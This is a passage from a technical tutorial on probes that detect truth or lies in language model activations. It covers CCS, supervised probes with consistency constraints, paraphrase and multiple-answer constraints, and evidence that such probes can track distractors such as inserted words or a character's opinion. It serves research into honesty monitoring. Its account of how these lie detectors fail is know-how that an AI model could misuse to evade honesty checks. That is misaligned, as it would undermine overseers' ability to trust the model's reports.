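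- **Compliance:** the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's reply is either "(13)" or "[11]".

A fourth test used 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. It placed true and false replies after the same persona prompt, so the prompt could not reveal the label. These are some of the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

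| Training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Persona replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in a chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Simple facts plus forced-opposite questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

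All but one of the existing probes scored below chance on compliance. The other scored 0.96 on compliance but 0.00 on persona belief, so it was no more reliable than the rest.

The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on simple facts and "forced-opposite" questions, where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The training data include both the right and wrong answers to these questions, labelled by whether they are correct. Because the wrong answer follows the instruction and is much more likely, truth no longer coincides with compliance or likelihood across the training data. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because the training data included similar conflicts. The 0.98 on persona replies is better evidence because the training data contained no personas, although persona prompts also push the model towards false answers.

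A probe can pass every listed test and still track a rival feature that the tests don't cover. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but its AUROC on the persona replies was 0.17.

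## Training a probe with consistency constraints

Labels can separate truth from a rival feature only if someone knows the answers to questions on which the two differ, and for hard questions perhaps nobody does. Logic provides weaker information, which we can use without knowing the answers. For example, "Titian painted this portrait" and "Titian did not paint this portrait" can't both be true, whoever painted it. A consistency constraint adds this information to the training loss, so the loss also penalises probes that fit the labels but contradict themselves on unlabelled statements.

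### The CCS procedure

CCS trains a probe without labels, using only logical consistency. Burns and colleagues start with contrast pairs and normalise the "Yes" and "No" copies separately, by subtracting each group's average activation. A single linear probe then maps each normalised activation to a probability that the copy is true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" copy and $p^-$ for the "No" copy. The estimated probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$.

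Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" copy a probability of 0.9 and the "No" copy 0.3. These sum to 1.2 instead of 1, so the consistency term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The confidence term is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and the loss is the sum of the two terms, 0.13. The estimated probability of "Yes" is $(0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8$.

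The loss needs both terms. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a consistency term of zero but a confidence term of 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0 has a confidence term of zero but a consistency term of 1. The loss reaches zero only when one copy scores 1 and the other scores 0.

### Adding consistency to a supervised probe

A supervised probe can use the same idea. With $n$ labelled statements and $m$ pairs, the combined objective is

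$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{label}}(i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(p_j^+ + p_j^- - 1\big)^2$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual logistic loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint. The pairs don't need labels, so they can come from the data on which you want to use the probe. Labelled pairs add little to the second sum, because a statement's label already determines the label of its negation. You can simply add the negation to the training set.

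The earlier difference-of-means probe for city statements gave "Paris is in France" a score of 5 and "Paris is not in France" a score of 3. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.953, so the consistency term is 0.89. A probe with scores of 5 and −5 has the same label loss on the affirmative sentence (0.007) and a consistency term of zero. The two probes are therefore indistinguishable using affirmative labels alone, but the second has a lower total loss for any positive $\lambda$.

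When both probabilities are near 1, the consistency term hardly changes with the weights, so training may correct the contradiction very slowly. One can instead penalise the scores before they become probabilities. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the two probabilities sum to one exactly when the two scores $s^+$ and $s^-$ sum to zero. The penalty $(s^+ + s^-)^2$ is convex in the weights of a linear probe, so it has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck.

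The labels usually make the probe confident, so the confidence term may be unnecessary unless the probe would otherwise output about 0.5 on every unlabelled pair. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) kept both terms, combining the CCS loss on unlabelled data from the target task with a supervised loss on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. The combination sometimes did better than other methods, but not reliably, on datasets designed to make such methods fail.

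### What each ingredient rules out

The three-direction model of negation shows what the constraint adds to labels. A statement's activation is $h = t\,a + t\,p\,b + p\,c$, where $t$ is its truth and $p$ its polarity, both $+1$ or $-1$. Write $w_a$, $w_b$ and $w_c$ for the products $w \cdot a$, $w \cdot b$ and $w \cdot c$. Negating a statement reverses both $t$ and $p$ but leaves $t\,p$ unchanged:

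$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{statement:}\quad & s = t\,w_a + t\,p\,w_b + p\,w_c \\
\text{negation:}\quad & s' = -t\,w_a + t\,p\,w_b - p\,w_c \\
\text{sum:}\quad & s + s' = 2\,t\,p\,w_b
\end{aligned}
$$

Requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite scores forces $w_b$ to zero. Labels on affirmative statements determine only the sum $w_a + w_b$, so they can't do this. If $w_b$ makes up most of that sum, the probe's scores are inverted on negated statements, as Poulis and colleagues found in early layers.

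The constraint doesn't rule out $c$, which only marks whether the sentence is negated. A probe can satisfy the constraint perfectly, with any level of confidence, by scoring every affirmative statement high and every negated one low. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes usually behaved this way.

Normalisation subtracts the average activation of the affirmative statements and of the negated ones separately. If half the statements in each group are true, those averages are $c$ and $-c$, so subtracting them removes $c$. With the constraint, balanced labels can also keep the probe from using $c$. The constraint forces the probe's constant to zero, so the constant can't cancel the shift that a nonzero $w_c$ would add to every affirmative score, true or false. With equal numbers of true and false statements, that shift raises the label loss. If 90% of the labelled statements are true, an upward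 shift can lower the loss, and the probe still uses $c$.

| Ingredient | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on affirmative statements | $w_a + w_b$ is positive | How much comes from $a$ and how much from $b$ |
| Consistency with the negations | $w_b = 0$ | The sign of $w_a$, and the size of $w_c$ |
| Separate normalisation | Removes $c$ | The sign of $w_a$, and the size of $w_b$ |

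In pairs that end in "Yes" and "No", $c$ marks the answer word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this as the most prominent difference between the two copies. After normalisation removes it, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either, because many features besides truth satisfy the CCS loss.

### Choosing λ without test labels

A safer way to choose $\lambda$ than by test-set score is to hold out some labelled statements like those used in training, raise $\lambda$ by factors of ten, and keep the largest value whose held-out loss is within one standard error of the lowest. Choosing it on the test set would give the constrained probe an unfair advantage over the others. The largest such value is a more sensible choice than the value with the lowest loss, because labels on affirmative statements can't distinguish consistent probes from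 inconsistent ones. They can only be used to detect when the constraint has become strong enough to interfere with the fit.

If you have labels for several kinds of statement, you can instead hold out one kind at a time and choose the $\lambda$ with the best average AUROC on the held-out kinds. This measures transfer directly, but that $\lambda$ may not suit the target data.

Choosing the sign of a CCS probe needs similar care. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever sign did better on the test set. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, uses training labels to set the sign instead. Its code returns 0.5 for an item if the calculation fails, so an AUROC of exactly 0.5 may mean the fit crashed.

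Logic can also show which end of the probe's scale means "true". If half of all statements are true and you join random pairs with "and", only a quarter of the combined statements are true, so the end where most of them fall should mean "false". Burns and colleagues suggested this method, and Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) used it in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

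### Why contrast pairs do most of the work

If a constrained probe beats an ordinary one, the improvement may come from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss. Scott Emmons, cited by Mallen and colleagues, argues that the pairs account for most of CCS's performance. A standard method that uses the top principal component of the differences within pairs, the direction in which they vary most, does nearly as well on the same pairs without the CCS loss.

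In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the principal component averaged 70.1%. On RoBERTa, one of the models tested, the principal component did better, with 65.7% against 62.1% for CCS. Some of the average gap may come from the cut-off, which CCS learns and the principal component method fixes at zero. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same pairs beat both by more than 12 points, so having labels mattered far more than the choice between the two unsupervised methods.

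A short calculation shows why the two methods behave alike. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the scores of the two copies along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Var}(s^+ - s^-) &= \mathbb{E}\big[(s^+ - s^-)^2\big] \\
&= \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s^+)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(s^-)^2\big]}_{\text{confidence}} \;\underbrace{-\,2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^+ s^-\big]}_{\text{consistency}}
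\end{aligned}
$$

The first part is large when scores are far from zero, and the second is large when the two copies have opposite scores. Maximising this variance therefore favours much the same properties as minimising the CCS loss.

If the answer to one question is "Yes" and the answer to another is "No", their pairs might score $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ along a truth direction. The variance of the difference within a pair is then $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. Both copies of a question have the same score along a topic direction, say $(1, 1)$ for one question and $(-1, -1)$ for the other, so the variance is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$.

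The principal component also uses consistency, so the near-tie shows that the CCS loss adds little to contrast pairs and a standard method, not that consistency is useless. The same applies to supervised probes. In the three-direction model, subtracting a negated statement's activation from the original statement's gives $2\,t\,a + 2\,p\,c$, which cancels $b$ without a consistency loss.

### A test with four arms

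A fair test of the constraint compares four probes with the same labelled statements, layer and token:

| Arm | What the probe reads at test time | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The statement | Labels |
| Paired | The statement and its negation | Labels |
| Consistent | The statement and its negation | Labels plus consistency |
| Mismatched | The statement and its negation | Labels plus consistency, with each statement matched to the negation of another |

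The last three arms score an item by subtracting the negation's score from the statement's. The mismatched arm shuffles which negation is paired with each statement, but only in the consistency loss, and preferably within a topic so that the wording stays similar. This arm shows how much of the gain comes from adding a penalty of any kind.

The three-direction model gives an example with exact numbers. Let the squared lengths of $a$ and $b$ be 1 and 4, and suppose normalisation has removed $c$. Each activation also has independent noise with variance 1 in every direction, and only affirmative statements have labels. Each probe minimises

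$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 - w \cdot (a + b) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s^+ + s^-)^2\big]$$

Without the last term, the solution is $a + b$, which has the same direction as the difference between the class averages. With $\lambda = 1$ in the last two arms, the results on negated statements are:

| Arm | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.03 |
| Paired | 0.81 |
| Consistent | 0.97 |
| Mismatched | 0.93 |

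Pairing alone raises the AUROC from 0.03 to 0.81, because subtracting the two scores cancels $b$. Adding the consistency loss raises it to 0.97 by reducing the weight on $b$, which contributes only noise after the subtraction. Without the paired arm, the whole rise would seem to come from the consistency loss.

Most of that second gain doesn't depend on logic either, and only the last 0.04 of AUROC requires the correct partners. For true pairs, the signal part of the penalty is $4w_b^2$, which penalizes $b$ alone. For mismatched pairs, it is $2w_a^2 + 2w_b^2$, an ordinary penalty on large scores. This still shrinks $b$ more than $a$ because $b$ is the larger component.

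| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Paired beats plain, and consistent ties with paired | The contrast pairs were enough |
| Consistent beats both paired and mismatched | The logical relation adds information |
| Consistent and mismatched tie, and both beat paired | The loss works as an ordinary penalty |
| Consistent does worse than paired | $\lambda$ is too large, or the loss favors another consistent feature |

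The mismatched arm should have its own $\lambda$, chosen by the same rule as the consistent arm's. Otherwise it may perform worse only because the penalty is too strong or too weak for it.

Mallen and colleagues ran something close to part of this test on their quirky models. These are the shares of the gap that four probes recovered when they trained on easy "Alice" questions and faced hard "Bob" ones:

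| Probe | Labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the prompt | Yes | 68% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 75% |
| CCS | Only for the sign | 54% |
| Top principal component | Only for the sign | 54% |

The seven-point gap between the two supervised probes doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because the plain probe reads the last token of the prompt and the paired probe reads the answer token. CCS doesn't test supervised training with consistency constraints either, since its loss doesn't use labels. It tied with the principal component, which is consistent with Emmons's argument. Unlabelled data from the target task didn't help CCS here. The share it recovered fell to 15% when its training data included all the questions.

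One finding from Mallen and colleagues favors the constraint. Some supervised probes that did well on Alice prompts failed on Bob prompts by following the model's false output. CCS and the principal component rarely failed this way, and their scores on Alice prompts predicted their scores on Bob prompts fairly well. Mallen and colleagues suggest giving a supervised probe the same tendency, which is the aim of the consistent arm.

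### Paraphrase invariance

A probe for truth should also give the same score to sentences with the same meaning. VINC-S, EleutherAI's method with a guaranteed global optimum, combines this condition with three others. Its name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Let $\bar s^+$ and $\bar s^-$ be the average scores over all paraphrases of a statement and of its negation. VINC-S chooses the direction of length 1 that maximises

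$$
\begin{aligned}
&k_1\big[\text{Var}(\bar s^+) + \text{Var}(\bar s^-)\big] \;-\; k_2\,V_{\text{para}} \\
&\;-\; 2k_3\,\text{Cov}(\bar s^+, \bar s^-) \;+\; k_4\,(m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}})^2
\end{aligned}
$$

$V_{\text{para}}$ is the average variance among paraphrases of the same sentence, and $m_{\text{true}}$ and $m_{\text{false}}$ are the average scores of labelled true and false statements. The constants $k_1$ to $k_4$ weight the conditions. Every term is quadratic in the probe's weights, so the best direction is an eigenvector. It is the difference of means if only $k_4$ is nonzero, and the principal component if only $k_1$ and $k_3$ are nonzero and they are equal.

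The EleutherAI team varied the constants on the quirky models and found only small effects. Negation consistency lowered the scores. The best settings all left it out and included the variance term, but their average AUROC of 0.648 was barely above the 0.63 for labels alone. The principal component scored 0.611. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly.

This is the most direct evidence against adding a negation term to a supervised probe, but it comes from a setup in which the term could add little. The team always scored a pair by the difference between its two copies, which cancels whatever they share, and reports that this step was often necessary for good results. The answer-token activations were also unusual for these models, because their fine-tuning involved only the prompt's last token.

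Paraphrases could constrain the probe more if they changed polarity. "Paris is in France" and "It is not true that Paris is outside France" have the same truth value but opposite polarity. In the three-direction model, their scores differ by $2\,t\,w_b + 2\,w_c$. Requiring equal scores within such pairs, for both true pairs and false pairs, forces $w_b$ and $w_c$ to zero. This prevents the probe from using the negation marker, which training on pairs of opposites does not prevent. EleutherAI's paraphrases came from prompt templates in different styles, so they probably ruled out stylistic features more than polarity.

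### Constraints on groups of answers

Questions with several possible answers allow stronger constraints. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, trained a small neural network without labels to choose among a model's solutions to a problem. They appended "This is a true answer." to one copy of each solution and "This is a false answer." to the other. The network reads an activation from each copy, and its loss has three parts:

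- **Negation:** the CCS loss on the two copies.
- **Same answer:** a penalty on the squared difference in probability between solutions that reach the same final answer.
- **One correct answer:** a penalty unless the probabilities of the different final answers sum to one, plus a term that discourages spreading them evenly.

For $M$ different answers with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the last part is

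$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k - 1\Big)^2 + H, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3. They sum to 1.2, so the penalty is 0.04, and the entropy $H$ is 0.96. Giving each answer a probability of one third removes the penalty but raises the entropy to 1.10. The total is zero only when one answer has probability 1 and the others have probability 0.

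This constraint rules out a probe that reads only the appended sentence. Such a probe would give every "true answer" copy a probability of 1, so with three different answers the first term would be $(3-1)^2 = 4$. When Wang and colleagues removed the constraint, the network moved towards exactly that solution. Without the negation loss, it tended to give both copies the same score. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with solutions from Mistral-7B:

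| Constraint removed | Summed scores | Highest single score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 50.4% |
| Negation | 51.8% | 34.8% |
| Same answer | 52.8% | 44.2% |
| One correct answer | 50.0% | 38.1% |

The first column gives results for adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, which favors common answers. The second gives results for picking the answer with the highest-scoring solution. This is a better test of the network itself, and the constraints matter much more there. Taking the most common answer scored 43.8%, and training the same network on labels gave 61.2%.

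Part of the success comes from counting how often each answer appears. Choosing the answer with the highest single score was correct 70.6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 83.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 76.0% and 89.5% for choosing the most common answer. Summing the scores for each answer beat choosing the most common answer on both models.

The constraints also don't always hold. In a check with a Qwen2.5 model, at least one of ten solutions was correct for about 91% of the GSM8K problems. On the rest, the loss trains the network to label a wrong answer as correct. Solutions with the same final answer can also differ in whether their reasoning is sound. For truth probes, statements such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", "… is Sydney" and "… is Melbourne" avoid both problems, as long as the list includes the correct answer.

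### Polarity-aware CCS

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, apply consistency conditions after training. They train an ordinary CCS probe on claims about social groups, each of which has a safe and a harmful version. Appending "Yes" and "No" gives four texts. Let $y$ and $n$ be the probe's probabilities for the safe claim with each answer, and $\bar y$ and $\bar n$ those for the harmful one. Two measures summarise them:

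$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{polar consistency} &= \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y - \bar n)^2 + (n - \bar y)^2\big] \\
\text{contradiction index} &= y\,\bar y + n\,\bar n
\end{aligned}
$$

A probe that accepts a safe claim should reject its harmful opposite, so polar consistency should be close to zero. It is negative if the "Yes" texts favor one claim and the "No" texts favor the other. The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. With $y = 0.92$, $n = 0.08$, $\bar y = 0.11$ and $\bar n = 0.89$, polar consistency is 0.001 and the contradiction index is 0.17.

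Neither measure shows which claim the probe scores higher, because swapping the safe and harmful claims leaves both measures unchanged. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also has a polar consistency of zero, and its contradiction index is 0.5. In the larger models, layers that separated safe from harmful claims with at least 75% accuracy had a median contradiction index of 0.41, so many of these probes were only slightly less contradictory than one that always outputs 0.5.

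The control is the most useful part for diagnosis. It replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so the two claims are no longer opposites but the sentences keep the same structure. In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. Mixing in pairs that express the contrast through different wording changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The probes were therefore sensitive to what "not" means, rather than only to the presence of an extra word. Mismatched pairs serve as the same kind of control for the training loss.

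### Labels from the model's own coherence

Logical consistency can also guide the choice of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent. For labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ on examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it tries to maximise

$$U = k \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) \;-\; I$$

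The first part, mutual predictability, measures how well the model predicts each label after seeing the others in its prompt. The second, $I$, counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled true. The constant $k$ sets their relative weight.

ICM usually starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises and sometimes if $U$ falls, though less often as the search continues. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the final labels and compared the result with CCS:

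| Task | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution correct?) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer true?) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

Fine-tuning on the correct labels gave 78.1% on GSM8K and 92.0% on TruthfulQA, so ICM came close to full supervision. The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better sign, which gave CCS an advantage in the comparison.

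Both methods use consistency, so the gap still doesn't measure its effect. They differ in almost everything else. CCS fits a linear probe to fixed activations, while ICM changes the model's weights and relies on mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues consider its most important part. Removing ICM's consistency check made its TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search without the check almost always gave every example the same label, so there the check mainly served to prevent this degenerate solution.

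A cleaner experiment would leave the language model unchanged and train the same linear probe on three sets of labels: those from ICM, those from ICM without the consistency check, and the correct ones.

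## Why a consistent probe may still not track truth

Suppose a probe scores 0.75 on new questions, and adding a consistency constraint raises the score to 0.90. The probe may still not track truth, because a probe can give consistent, confident outputs for many properties of a question. The constraint may have moved it to a property that happens to match the answers in the test set.

### A zero-loss probe for any set of answers

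Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any way of sorting questions into "yes" and "no", some probe sorts them that way and has a CCS loss of zero. The proof builds the probe:

1. Choose any rule $h$ that gives each question a 1 or a 0. It can ignore truth completely.
2. Let the probe output $h$ on the "Yes" copy of the question and $1-h$ on the "No" copy.
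3. The two outputs sum to one, so the consistency term is zero.
4. One of the outputs is 0, so the confidence term is zero.
5. The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is $h$.

Take the questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Is the sun a star?", and let $h$ be 1 if the question begins with "Is".

| Text | Truth probe | First-word probe |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 0 |
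| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | 1 |
| Is the sun a star? Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Is the sun a star? No | 0 | 0 |

Both probes have zero loss, but the second gets the question about cats wrong. For $n$ questions there are $2^n$ such rules, and the loss can't distinguish any of them from truth.

Real probes never reach a loss of exactly zero, so a second theorem covers imperfect ones. Suppose we replace both of a probe's outputs $p$ with $1-p$ on any questions we choose. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.1 and 0.7. Their sum still differs from 1 by 0.2, so the consistency term stays at 0.04. In the corrected loss that Farquhar and colleagues use, the confidence term measures the distance to the nearest of 0 and 1, so it also stays the same, and the altered probe has the same loss even though it gives different answers.

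Both proofs assume that the probe can output any number for any text, which a linear probe can't do. Let $r$ be $+1$ if the text ends in "Yes" and $-1$ if it ends in "No", and let $d$ be $+1$ if the question begins with "Is" and $-1$ otherwise. The first-word probe needs a score of $r\,d$. No weighted sum of $r$ and $d$ gives that product, so a linear probe can track the first word only if the model already stores $r\,d$ along a separate direction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't show that a linear probe can express the arbitrary rules or that training would find them.

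But truth has the same form. If $y$ is $+1$ when the right answer is "Yes" and $-1$ when it is "No", a copy is true exactly when $r\,y = +1$. CCS therefore works only if the model stores this product, and the model may also store other products of the same kind.

### Inserted words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS learns such features in practice by adding distractions to the prompts. They used three models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and ran each method from 50 random starts. In one task, which was to judge whether a film review was positive, they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both prompts in each pair.

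On Chinchilla, the accuracy of every unsupervised method fell to about 50%. The top principal component and a clustering method predicted the inserted word instead. The CCS runs split into two groups, and many of them identified the word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. On a task about the topic of a text, the top principal component still mostly predicted the right answer despite the distraction.

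A second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model was more resistant, and Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat the opinion several times to get a clear effect. They also point out that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, because a probe that checks whether Alice's word matches the answer word would give the same results.

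In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies, but didn't include her answer to the question being asked. Almost half the CCS runs on Chinchilla predicted the answer Alice would give to questions about companies, but remained accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* later repeated the experiments on newer models and found weaker effects. With random words, CCS on Mistral-7B again fell almost to chance, at 53%. With Alice's opinion it scored 56%, but the probe matched her opinion in only a few runs. The third experiment didn't replicate on any of the three models tested.

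### The dispute over exclusive-ors

Samuel Marks, who had studied truth directions with Tegmark, doubted that the banana result was possible, because a probe that depends only on the inserted word gives both copies of a pair the same score. If both scores are 1, the consistency term of the CCS loss is 1, its maximum, so CCS should never converge on such a probe.

Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that the probe had learned the exclusive-or of the inserted word and the answer word. An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In $\pm1$ notation, it is the product $r\,d$, up to sign. Subtracting each group's average from the "Yes" copies and the "No" copies removes $r$ but leaves $r\,d$, because $r\,d$ is $+1$ as often as $-1$ in each group.

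This explanation requires the model to store the exclusive-or of two unrelated features linearly, and Marks argued that this would make probes fail far more often than they do. Suppose a model stores truth and the exclusive-or of truth and topic equally strongly. A probe trained on one topic would give both the same weight. On another topic, the exclusive-or's contribution would change sign and cancel that of truth, so the probe's accuracy would fall to chance.

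Marks tried to refute the claim, but his experiment supported it. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of plain and negated statements about cities and trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B. The probes read the exclusive-or of the name and the negation almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for it. They still did so after he centred the plain and negated statements separately, the kind of normalisation CCS uses.

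When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the name and the negation, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than 75%. A probe that detects whether at least one of the two is present gets that score even if the model stores no exclusive-or, because its answer matches the exclusive-or in three of the four cases. The exclusive-or feature therefore depended on something the model had learned. Another researcher's early attempt with names and product reviews on a different model also reached only 75%, so models may not store every exclusive-or.

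The activations also varied much less along the exclusive-or than along the name or the negation, which explains why probes can still transfer. If the exclusive-or component is half as long as the one for truth, a difference-of-means probe gives true statements a score proportional to $1 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac54$ on the training topic and $1 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$ on the new one. The score on the new topic has the right sign and 60% of the original strength. In the same experiment, a probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements.

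*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) offers a possible reason why exclusive-ors are readable but weak. The paper trained a one-layer toy network to compute "and" for every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs switched on at a time. For any two inputs, the neurons fell into four groups with different responses, and a weighted sum of the groups can give any function of the two inputs. The exclusive-or is therefore readable as a by-product of computing "and". But with the paper's illustrative numbers, the weight vector that reads the exclusive-or is about 2.4 times as long as the one that reads a single input, so a penalty on large weights favors the single input. Language models aren't trained to combine every pair of inputs, so the match is only suggestive.

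Some exclusive-ors are useful to a model. In Llama-2-7B, Schouten and Bloem found three perpendicular directions for statements about cities: one for truth, one for negation, and one for whether the statement would be true without its "not". Each of these properties is the exclusive-or of the other two, up to sign.

### Why the most prominent feature tends to win

If many features satisfy the loss, something else must determine which one CCS finds. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each term of the loss alone on five datasets where ordinary CCS worked well. Average accuracy was 81% to 100% with only the confidence term and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term.

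The confidence term rewards scores far from zero, which are easiest to get along directions where the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with that term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. Probes trained with the consistency term alone ended up with directions of almost no variance, where any two scores sum to about zero, so their agreement is not evidence that the probe tracks truth. CCS therefore finds truth when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs.

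You can check this before training by comparing the eigenvalues from Schouten and Bloem's exact method. On product reviews, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, which suggests that the pairs isolate one feature. On datasets where CCS runs disagreed, the eigenvalues were closer together. A single large eigenvalue still doesn't show which feature the pairs isolate, and it could be the exclusive-or with "Banana".

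*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tries to remove prominent distractions. It averages the two copies of each pair, which cancels anything that changes with the answer word, groups similar pairs, and normalises each group separately. Within a group that all ends in "Banana", $d$ is constant, so $r\,d$ is the same for every "Yes" copy and subtracting the average removes it. Truth survives because the right answer still varies within the group. These are the accuracies on Mistral-7B:

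| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clustering | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |

Clustering helps only if the groups match the distraction. When the paper varied the prompt on a set of common true and false claims, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful professor. Clustering changed neither score by more than a point. Logistic regression scored 81% with both prompts, so the change in wording affected what CCS found much more than it affected the information available to a probe.

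### Twenty probes instead of a short list

Burns had hoped that few enough features in a model would behave like truth for researchers to check each one. Farquhar and colleagues argue there will be many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. They also cite Fabien Roger, who built several accurate probes from the same activations.

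Roger ran the deletion experiment on UnifiedQA for 20 rounds and got 20 perpendicular CCS probes of similar accuracy. Combinations of these probes often worked well too. If each probe can be either included or left out, there are $2^{20}$ possible combinations, or about a million. Choosing one of them takes 20 bits of information, compared with between four and five bits for choosing one of the 20 separate probes.

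The probes were all accurate on the same questions, so they could be noisy readings of one feature rather than evidence that the model has 20 different concepts of truth. Only labels for questions on which the probes disagree can narrow down the candidates. In the best case, each such label would eliminate half of the remaining probes, so 20 labels would be enough. But these may be the questions that nobody can answer.

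The evidence that the probes are consistent is weaker than the evidence that they are accurate. Roger found that the CCS loss on test data was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. A probe can have a high loss and still answer correctly. For example, if the right answer is "Yes" and a probe gives the "Yes" copy 0.95 and the "No" copy 0.6, the average of 0.95 and 1 − 0.6 is 0.675, so the probe answers "Yes", but its loss is 0.66. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a probe is consistent on new pairs, and that requires a separate measurement.

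### Combined training under harder conditions

Adding labels to the CCS loss might solve these problems. Labels on easy questions could rule out the wrong features, while the CCS loss could adapt the probe to hard questions. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues compared this combination with prompting, CCS, the top principal component, supervised training on easy questions alone, and ensembles of up to 256 probes. The easy examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

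The experiments used versions of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text. The tests with prominent distractions and with unbalanced maths data used the 8-billion-parameter version, and the test with questions without factual answers used the 70-billion-parameter version. The test on judging sequences of computer commands used both.

**A consistent probe may track a prominent feature other than truth.** The methods had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem from GSM8K. In one version, the prompt said that a professor favored a particular answer, chosen at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. The extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by at most 5 points, and the different tense by at most 2.

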